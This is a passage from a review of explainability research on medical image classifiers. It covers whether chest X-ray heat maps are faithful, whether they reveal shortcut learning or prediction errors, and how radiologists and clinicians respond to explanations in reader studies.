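In the invented metal-letter case, a red patch over the letter would have been faithful, but a location test would have counted it as a miss. Arun and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their study. A network may rely on a chest drain that lies mostly outside the marked area, or on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine and the patient is probably in hospital.

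According to Saporta and colleagues, a heat map may mark the wrong place because the network relies on the wrong part of the image, because the map misrepresents what the network relies on, or for both reasons. They worry most about a faulty map of a sound network, because it might lead a hospital to reject the network. They conclude that their results can't show whether the networks or the maps were at fault.

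A well-placed heat map is also ambiguous, because it can cover the disease while the network relies on something else, as in the same invented case. Both teams compared methods on a fixed network, which removes one unknown, but the method that best matches the radiologists still may not be the one that best describes the network.

One of the maps in Qiu's study doesn't use the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's output. It uses a separate network, trained without diagnosis labels, to compare each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays, and marks whatever looks unusual. On ChestX-ray14 this map was still correct 50% of the time, about as often as the classifier's class activation map (48%).

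Multiplying the two maps raised the figure to 60% but lowered the correlation with the occlusion results on all three networks, from 0.22 to 0.15 on the DenseNet. Qiu, who devised the combination, therefore recommends it only for finding the disease, and recommends the plain class activation map for explaining the classifier's score.

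## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts and wrong predictions

A heat map that misses the radiologists' outlines could still be useful if it helped people notice that a classifier was relying on a shortcut or was wrong about a particular patient. Researchers have found shortcuts in several chest X-ray classifiers, but they did not find them with heat maps alone.

### How researchers found the known shortcuts

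In the best-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained a DenseNet to detect pneumonia on pooled X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% of images had the pneumonia label, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

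The pooled AUROC is so high because it often compares a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and a classifier can rank that pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the rise on the pooled images is clear.

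The evidence therefore came from outside test data and controlled sampling. The team drew its heat maps for a different network, which it had trained to identify the hospital. Some of these maps marked the metal token that radiographers place on the patient. But on average 36 of the 49 cells in the grid were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and a red patch cannot isolate a cue that is spread across most of the image. The team had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai's archive stored its emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours.

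Heat maps contributed more to revealing shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built their training data as many teams had, taking COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites and all other images from ChestX-ray14. Their network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Its heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the haziness of the lungs, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

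DeGrave and colleagues got their decisive evidence by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Without such an edit, a marked object is only a suspected shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports gradient maps that marked monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, and rightly calls these possible shortcuts.

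DeGrave and colleagues also found that some differences in patient positioning appeared in both of their datasets. A network that uses these differences will do well at the new hospital too, so a good result on outside data doesn't rule out a shortcut.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, compares a classifier's performance on pneumothorax X-rays with and without a chest drain. It reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its data show a drain, which means that doctors had already treated the patient. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without, which are the ones a hospital most needs to catch.

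Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a network trained on CheXpert. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience labelled the drains in the CheXpert images, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the drain labels for ChestX-ray14. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On ChestX-ray14, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. The gap doesn't quite prove that the network looks for drains, since a collapse large enough to need one may also be easier to see. But some of these patients' lungs may already have re-expanded, which would make the collapse harder to see. To allow for positive labels on post-treatment images in ChestX-ray14, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist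 outlined every pneumothorax.

Subgroup comparisons work only if someone has thought of the subgroup and labelled it. The automatic alternative is to look for clusters of errors among the network's internal features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that this method may miss differences in how the images were taken, because training pushes a network to discard nuisance variation.

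Some shortcuts also have no single location. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) reports that networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with an AUROC above 0.90, and that they use these attributes when the training data link them to a disease. A standard network trained on data in which heart failure was correlated with old age had an AUROC of only 0.66 on patients for whom the correlation didn't hold. Signs of age are spread over the bones, the heart and the large vessels, so a heat map of this shortcut could look much like a heat map of heart failure.

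Covering the anatomy can reveal that the rest of an X-ray contains predictive information. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked the clinically relevant parts of X-rays from PadChest, and every network they trained on the collection still did better than chance. This suggests that the data may contain shortcuts, but it doesn't identify them. Some of the signal may be legitimate, since the outline of a mask that follows the anatomy can reveal an enlarged heart.

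### Planting a shortcut

With real shortcuts, nobody knows for certain what the network uses. The planted-shortcut test described earlier avoids this problem by adding an artificial cue to diseased training images. The test also needs a control, a classifier trained without the cue, whose explanations should not mark the cue.

Experimenters also have to confirm that the trained classifier relies on the cue. The simplest way is to add the cue to new images and record how often the prediction changes. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes another way, which uses two test sets. One has the symbol for a disease on every diseased image, and the other has the same symbol on every healthy image. A network that relies on the symbol does very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

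*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) applied the planted-shortcut test to CheXpert images, with an enlarged heart as the diagnosis. It used three cues modelled on real artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted dark area covering the bottom of the picture. Each cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images in both the training and test sets. AUROC rose with the percentage and came close to 1 when every diseased image had the cue, so choosing a classifier by its test results would have favoured the worst ones.

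The team applied five explanation methods to a standard network: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP, and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the X-ray that change the prediction. They also tested Attri-Net, an interpretable classifier. For each disease, Attri-Net generates a map of the evidence in the X-ray, and a logistic regression computes the score from the maps.

Sun and colleagues measured what share of the cue's pixels were among the 10% that an explanation credited most. A random map would score about 0.1, and the measure doesn't penalise maps that also mark other areas. They also checked whether the explanation changed when they added the cue and the prediction flipped. SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because it credits whole patches of the image, and a patch can cover a small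 tag completely but not a long thin line. Attri-Net was the only method that marked the lines in a way people could recognise. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation gave the cue about the same credit whether or not the training images had contained it.

That comparison with uncontaminated training is slightly flawed because the team expected a good explanation to ignore the cue if the training data didn't contain it. They counted only images whose prediction flipped when they added the cue, so the cue did affect those predictions, and a faithful explanation should mark it.

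Attri-Net's result gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models, as Sun and colleagues claim, but it comes from one readable model and one diagnosis. Also, only Attri-Net's maps and the steps after them are readable, because a deep network generates the maps.

Later work edits anatomy instead of adding letters to the images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that modifies real chest X-rays so that engineers can measure how much a shortcut affects a classifier, not just detect it. Adding the edited images to the training data reduced the use of shortcuts and improved results on X-rays from four collections, two of which had supplied no training images.

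### When nobody suspects the cue

In these tests the experimenters knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't know this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it switched more than 85% of other images to the class linked to it, and as normal if none of the cues switched more than 10%.

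For the tag, they compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using the same similarity index as Arun and colleagues. In each table cell, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal network shown the same tagged images.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
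| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they marked it nearly as strongly when the network didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag more strongly in the normal network than in the one that used the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the network used it. When the network depended on the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed this.

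Even a perfect heat map can't mark the tag on images that lack it. When the team compared the two networks' maps for these images, the similarity for hands was only 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods. This difference would help only someone who had a normal network for comparison, and even then it would be weak evidence, because Arun and colleagues found differences at least as large between two trainings of the same network.

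In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about possible spurious cues. Among those who didn't, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who knew about the cues and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought to name.

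*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about a network's dependence on a cue. It finds that they often contain a good deal, but in a form that people can't see. If so, software that compares many explanations may find shortcuts that a person looking at one heat map would miss.

### Well-placed maps on networks that fail elsewhere

A developer might instead try to remove shortcuts by training a network until its heat maps stay on the anatomy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They created shortcuts by choosing which X-rays to include, without drawing anything on the images. In one experiment, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test set reversed these proportions. In the other,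 pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front), and the test set reversed the correlation.

The team then tried several ways of discouraging the network from using anything outside a marked area, which was a circle that left out the edges of the image for hearts and the radiologists' boxes for pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC on the reversed test set and the overlap between the marked area and the heat maps, which were made with integrated gradients.

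| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambling pixels outside the area | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalising gradients outside the area | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Matching features with and without the scrambling | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

For hearts, feature matching moved the maps much closer to the marked area but raised the AUROC by only 0.03. For pneumonia, it raised the AUROC from 0.20, far worse than chance, to 0.68, while the maps' overlap with the marked area fell almost to zero. Across all the networks they trained, Viviano and colleagues found no relation between better maps and better results on the reversed data.

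One reason may be that a shortcut can lie inside the marked area, since hospitals' images differ in contrast and sharpness over the lungs and heart as well as in the corners. The pneumonia maps also had so little overlap that a relation would have been hard to detect. The team used small datasets and extreme shifts, so a weaker relation may exist in ordinary conditions. But a map that stays on the lungs doesn't guarantee that the network uses no shortcut.

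### Three hospitals and 303,768 decisions

A hospital using a classifier usually wants to know whether its result for a particular patient is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues ran the largest test of whether heat maps help with that. They tested their DenseNet and vision transformer on 21,834 X-rays from the NIH that neither network had seen in training, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, counting each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding as one decision.

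Depending on the network and hospital, between 47% and 66% of the findings the two networks reported were false alarms according to the labels. At Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was lower for the transformer (38.1%) than for the DenseNet (57.5%), and both were far below the radiologists' 88.8%.

A new hospital has no outlines to compare with, so the team needed a measure that a computer could calculate for any X-ray. Software outlined a chest region $R$ around the lungs and heart. If $L(u)$ is the heat at pixel $u$ and $\Omega$ is the whole image, the map's anatomical enrichment is

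$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,\big/\,|\Omega|}$$

If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is $E=0.8/0.5=1.6$. A map with the same heat everywhere has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the picture matters because some hospitals frame the chest more tightly than others.

Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues hypothesized that heat maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that false alarms would have less concentrated maps than correct findings, and that enrichment would improve an error detector based on the network's confidence.

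The heat maps shifted between hospitals. For the DenseNet, they were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For the transformer, they were more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A hospital could perhaps use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training data, but not to tell whether the results have become less reliable.

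To test the other two hypotheses, the team calculated an AUROC for detecting errors, which is how often a correct finding scored higher than a false alarm. They measured confidence by how far a prediction lay above the reporting threshold and by how well the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They combined these measures, with or without enrichment, in a logistic regression fitted on half of the NIH test patients.

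| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet: enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet: change from adding enrichment to confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer: change from adding enrichment to confidence | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to guessing everywhere except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the distance from the threshold did better, at 0.685. Adding enrichment to confidence improved the result by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any hospital. Enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence among the reported findings, so its failure wasn't simply due to overlap with confidence. A more likely reason, as noted earlier, is that false alarms, like correct findings, can arise from something in the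 chest.

Even confidence was only a modest guide to which findings were false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping the half farthest above the threshold cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment gave a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every finding.

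### Why the relation reversed

In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detector clearly worse. At the NIH, for a given level of confidence, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative coefficient (−0.071). In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, and refitting the regression there gave +0.348, so the NIH coefficient had the wrong sign for Hanoi. The relationship also reversed for LIME and SHAP maps, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

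Much of the link between enrichment and errors probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose every report of an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.8 and every report of a nodule has 1.4. At one hospital, 30% of the heart reports and 40% of the nodule reports are correct. At another, 60% of the heart reports and 30% of the nodule reports are correct. Enrichment can't separate right from wrong within either finding, but across all reports, higher enrichment goes with errors at the first hospital and with correct answers at the second. The real data fit this explanation. Within single findings, the DenseNet's typical AUROC for detecting errors from enrichment was close to chance (0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi).

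The labels may have contributed too. Software extracted the NIH labels from reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels. Some predictions counted as false alarms in the NIH data are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their heat maps would look as good as those for correct predictions.

Refitting the detector with labelled images from each hospital didn't reliably improve error detection for reported findings. It helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. In these cases, the network tends to have found concentrated evidence that fell just short of the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis afterwards, and think a hospital would do better to use its labelled images to adjust the thresholds.

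The study tested only one crude summary of a heat map. The enrichment ratio measures whether the heat is in the chest, not whether it is on the finding, so a map centred on a chest drain can score as well as one centred on the finding. A summary that compared explanation methods might do better, since LIME often disagreed with Grad-CAM and SHAP. The study also had no human readers, and a radiologist may notice things in a heat map that a single ratio leaves out. The results do rule out using this ratio as an automatic alarm.

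### Planting a shortcut in an atom model

The planted-shortcut test would suit the childhood pneumonia model because it trains in minutes. An engineer could add a white letter to a corner of half the pneumonia images, relearn the atoms and coefficients, and add the letter to healthy children's X-rays to see whether their scores rise.

For a filter-based model, she can calculate the rise exactly. If $s$ is the brightness that the letter adds to each pixel, the score changes by $\beta^{T}W^{T}s$, which is the template's weight times the added brightness, summed over the pixels under the letter. A letter that fills a square of 15 by 15 pixels, or 0.7% of the picture, and adds a brightness of 1 to each pixel raises the score by 2.25 if the template's weight there is 0.01 per pixel. The odds of pneumonia then become about 9.5 times as high. For a feature-based model, she would have to compute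 the codes again to find the rise.

The next question is whether the atoms and coefficients reveal the letter to someone who doesn't know about it. There are several possible outcomes:

- One atom shows the letter and has a large positive coefficient. The explanation has passed.
- The score rises, but the letter is spread faintly over many atoms that look like ordinary chests. The explanation has failed, although the arithmetic above would still expose the shortcut to anyone who thought of testing for a letter.
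- The score doesn't rise, because so small a letter hardly affects the reconstruction error and no atom represents it. The model has avoided the shortcut, so there is nothing to explain.

The weight on reconstruction, $\xi$, should affect which of these happens, so the engineer would need to try several values and repeat each fit. She should also add the letter equally often to X-rays of sick and healthy children. An atom for the letter might still appear, because it helps reconstruct the images, but its coefficient should be close to zero. If it were, the atom model would have avoided the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in heat maps. A planted difference in contrast would be a harder test, because it has no shape for an atom to show.

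There may be no published test of whether an NMF or supervised dictionary model of chest X-rays reveals a planted shortcut. Lee and colleagues didn't plant one in their X-rays. Their experiment with handwritten digits was similar in that they knew what the labels depended on, and there the recognisable atoms were misleading. The nearest test on chest X-rays is in *Attri-Net* (2024), which planted a tag in half of CheXpert's enlarged-heart images and checked whether the model's overall explanation, rather than its explanation of a single X-ray, revealed the tag. But Attri-Net generates a new map for each patient and has no fixed dictionary.

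Sparse autoencoders can also be used to look for shortcuts, as Fel and colleagues did, and they have already produced atoms for chest tubes. An engineer could plant a tag in the images and check whether an atom for the tag appears, whether a person or language model that doesn't know about the tag names the atom correctly, and whether removing the atom cancels the tag's effect on the score.

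## Whether clinicians understand and benefit from explanations

Researchers measure at least four things when they test explanations on clinicians: whether clinicians like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's behavior, whether they diagnose more accurately with it, and whether they reject the model's wrong advice. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others, and none of them establishes that an explanation is faithful.

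### Liking an explanation

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, 15% of them students. Respondents used four questions to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, and the absence of any explanation, from 1 to 5. Although 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnoses, respondents rated heat maps lower than no explanation on three of the four questions.

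| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Wagner and Schlippe created the favourite format, a box with a report, by adding a report to an image from a public collection. The high ratings therefore show that people liked the format, but they don't show whether the box and text reflect a classifier's reasoning.

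The participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation, and half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of their own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Participants made the most wrong diagnoses with heat maps, but each kind of explanation had so few cases that the heat map cases may have been harder.

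In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) also found that clinicians disliked heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's answer, 20 with a Grad-CAM map as well, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both. Participants ranked the written explanations first and the heat maps last, below the AI's answer alone. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier supplied all the answers.

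An explanation that readers dislike can still reveal a system's errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about three explanations of a system for cancer staging (grading how far a tumour has spread). Readers found one explanation too abstract to be of much use, and it often undermined their trust. But it also appropriately lowered their confidence when it revealed errors in the system's overall decision.

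### What readers see in a marked area

A reader has to recognise what a heat map marks to benefit from it. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested this with 36 radiologists and 20 lung CT scans. Software hid one small block of each scan at a time and marked the blocks that most affected the AI's cancer score. The radiologists then described the marked areas in their own words.

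The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only five of 41 areas. The AI had wrongly called three benign scans malignant, and most of the radiologists called the marked area on each of these scans a nodule. They used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often for these areas than for areas on the benign scans that the AI classified correctly. Seeing what the AI had relied on would therefore probably not have helped them overrule it. The AI may have made a mistake that people make too, in which case a faithful map would look convincing.

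Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared heat maps with eye-tracking records from five radiologists who had read the same 91 chest X-rays. A plain outline of the lung region matched a group of radiologists' gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did (correlations of 0.637 and 0.632), because radiologists mostly look at the lungs.

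The team corrected for this by subtracting each map's correlation with the average gaze pattern. After the correction, the best Grad-CAM maps scored 0.029 and the radiologists scored 0.028 against one another. These scores match mainly because both are close to zero, though the paper treats the match as a success for heat maps. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, Grad-CAM scored 0.529 and the radiologists 0.558.

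Gaze is also an odd standard for an explanation. Radiologists look at areas to check that they are normal, whereas a heat map should mark the evidence for a finding. The best-scoring maps in the study averaged the evidence for all 14 labels, so they didn't explain any single diagnosis.

### Diagnosing more accurately

The largest recent gain comes from a study of written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 CT or MRI cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2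 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

The reasoning may not explain all of the improvement, because it came with more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the team kept only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. This comparison has fewer cases and leaves out some where the AI made the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct.

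Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians catch the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support to this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the short output. With the list of five diagnoses, they adopted the first one 80.0% of the time. These figures come from partly different cases, because GPT-4's mistakes varied with the format.

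Several studies of images compare AI advice with and without an explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) had radiologists look for lung lesions on chest X-rays, with or without heat maps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested dermatologists first with an AI's prediction and then with an explanation added. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of neurosurgeons who read brain scans with SmoothGrad maps. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases with chest X-rays to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The first two rows of the table give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of diseased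 cases and the share of healthy cases that readers got right.

| Readers and cases | AI advice alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, 50 chest X-rays | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, 25 brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 457 clinicians, cases of respiratory failure | 75.9% | 77.4% |

The radiologists' gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) is the best evidence for heat maps on chest X-rays. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracies imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without heat maps and 77% with them.

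The other gains were smaller. Among the dermatologists, 34 improved with the explanation, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The neurosurgeons' gain from the explanation was not statistically significant, although the AI's prediction alone had raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. The review rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias.

Some reader studies can't isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors read each X-ray without AI and then immediately read it again with the AI's heat map. With this design, an improvement could come from the AI's advice, the heat map or the second look.

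In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by showing the network's prediction from the start. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, judged 160 X-rays with the prediction alone and then with a heat map added. The heat maps included 70 Grad-CAM maps, 70 maps based on the network's attention, ten artificial maps made from outlines of the pneumothorax, and ten random patterns.

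The maps hardly changed the radiologists' decisions. The three radiologists each read 110 X-rays with a pneumothorax, which gave them 330 chances to find one. They found 211 before seeing the maps and 216 afterwards, and the number of healthy X-rays they cleared did not change. Grad-CAM brought no improvement, and the attention maps accounted for three of the five extra detections.

The radiologists nevertheless rated 47% of the attention maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps as useful. When the network had correctly found a pneumothorax, the two methods did about equally well, with 47 and 46 useful ratings out of 90. Most of the difference came from wrong predictions, where the radiologists rated attention maps useful 41 times out of 90 and Grad-CAM maps 27 times. A map of a wrong prediction may be useful because it helps the reader notice the mistake, but a reader who believed the prediction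 might also call the map useful. When the network was right, the radiologists rated even the artificial maps, which marked the right place by design, as useful only 19 times out of 30.

### Rejecting wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model trained to be biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map marked signs of low bone density, which indicate age but not pneumonia. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to ignore the prediction.

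Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points when clinicians saw only the predictions and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, which doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but most of the drop in accuracy remained even though the heat maps showed that the models relied on the wrong evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions only the 9.1-point fall, which can give the impression that the explanations caused it, although clinicians did slightly worse without them.

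Wollek and colleagues' counts support the same conclusion. When the network had correctly found a pneumothorax, radiologists shown only its prediction found it in 162 of 210 readings. When the network had missed one, they found it in 49 of 120 readings before seeing the map and in 51 afterwards. The missed cases were probably harder to see, so not all of the gap is due to the network's influence, but the maps did little to close it.

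Explanations can make people follow advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment run in 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. The design was split evenly between local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the diagnosis.

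When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time if they saw boxes and 85.3% if they saw typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They also spent less time considering the advice when they saw boxes, and agreed with it more quickly whether or not it was correct. If these figures hold elsewhere, average accuracy will be higher with boxes than with examples as long as the AI is usually right, but physicians will still accept most of its mistakes. Radiologists had drawn the boxes to suit the advice, so the boxes were plausible by design and didn't show how any model worked. The experiment had no group without explanations.

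Kayser and colleagues did include such a group. They also had three expert radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. An explanation can correctly describe a haze in the lower lung and still support the wrong cause of it.

The AI was right 70% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. Participants liked text explanations best, but when the AI's advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heat maps together. If the text accompanying the wrong advice was largely correct, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

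Heat maps weren't reliably safe either. When a good map accompanied a wrong diagnosis, or a poor map accompanied a right one, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants were most accurate with text and heat maps together, scoring 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone. A hospital can't show only the helpful combinations, because it would need to know in advance which advice was wrong. Explanations also slowed participants, who spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with text and a heat map.

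A poor map can also make readers reject correct advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the AI correctly called malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the AI's heat map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. This was one of four cases selected as controversial, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

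Experience may offer some protection against over-reliance on AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

### Predicting what a linear model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. None of the chest X-ray studies above tested this. Kayser and colleagues consider the test hard to apply in radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations are complex.

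The best-known test of whether people can do this with coefficients used the prices of flats in New York. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants in all. They showed people a linear model that estimated prices from two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the model's estimates.

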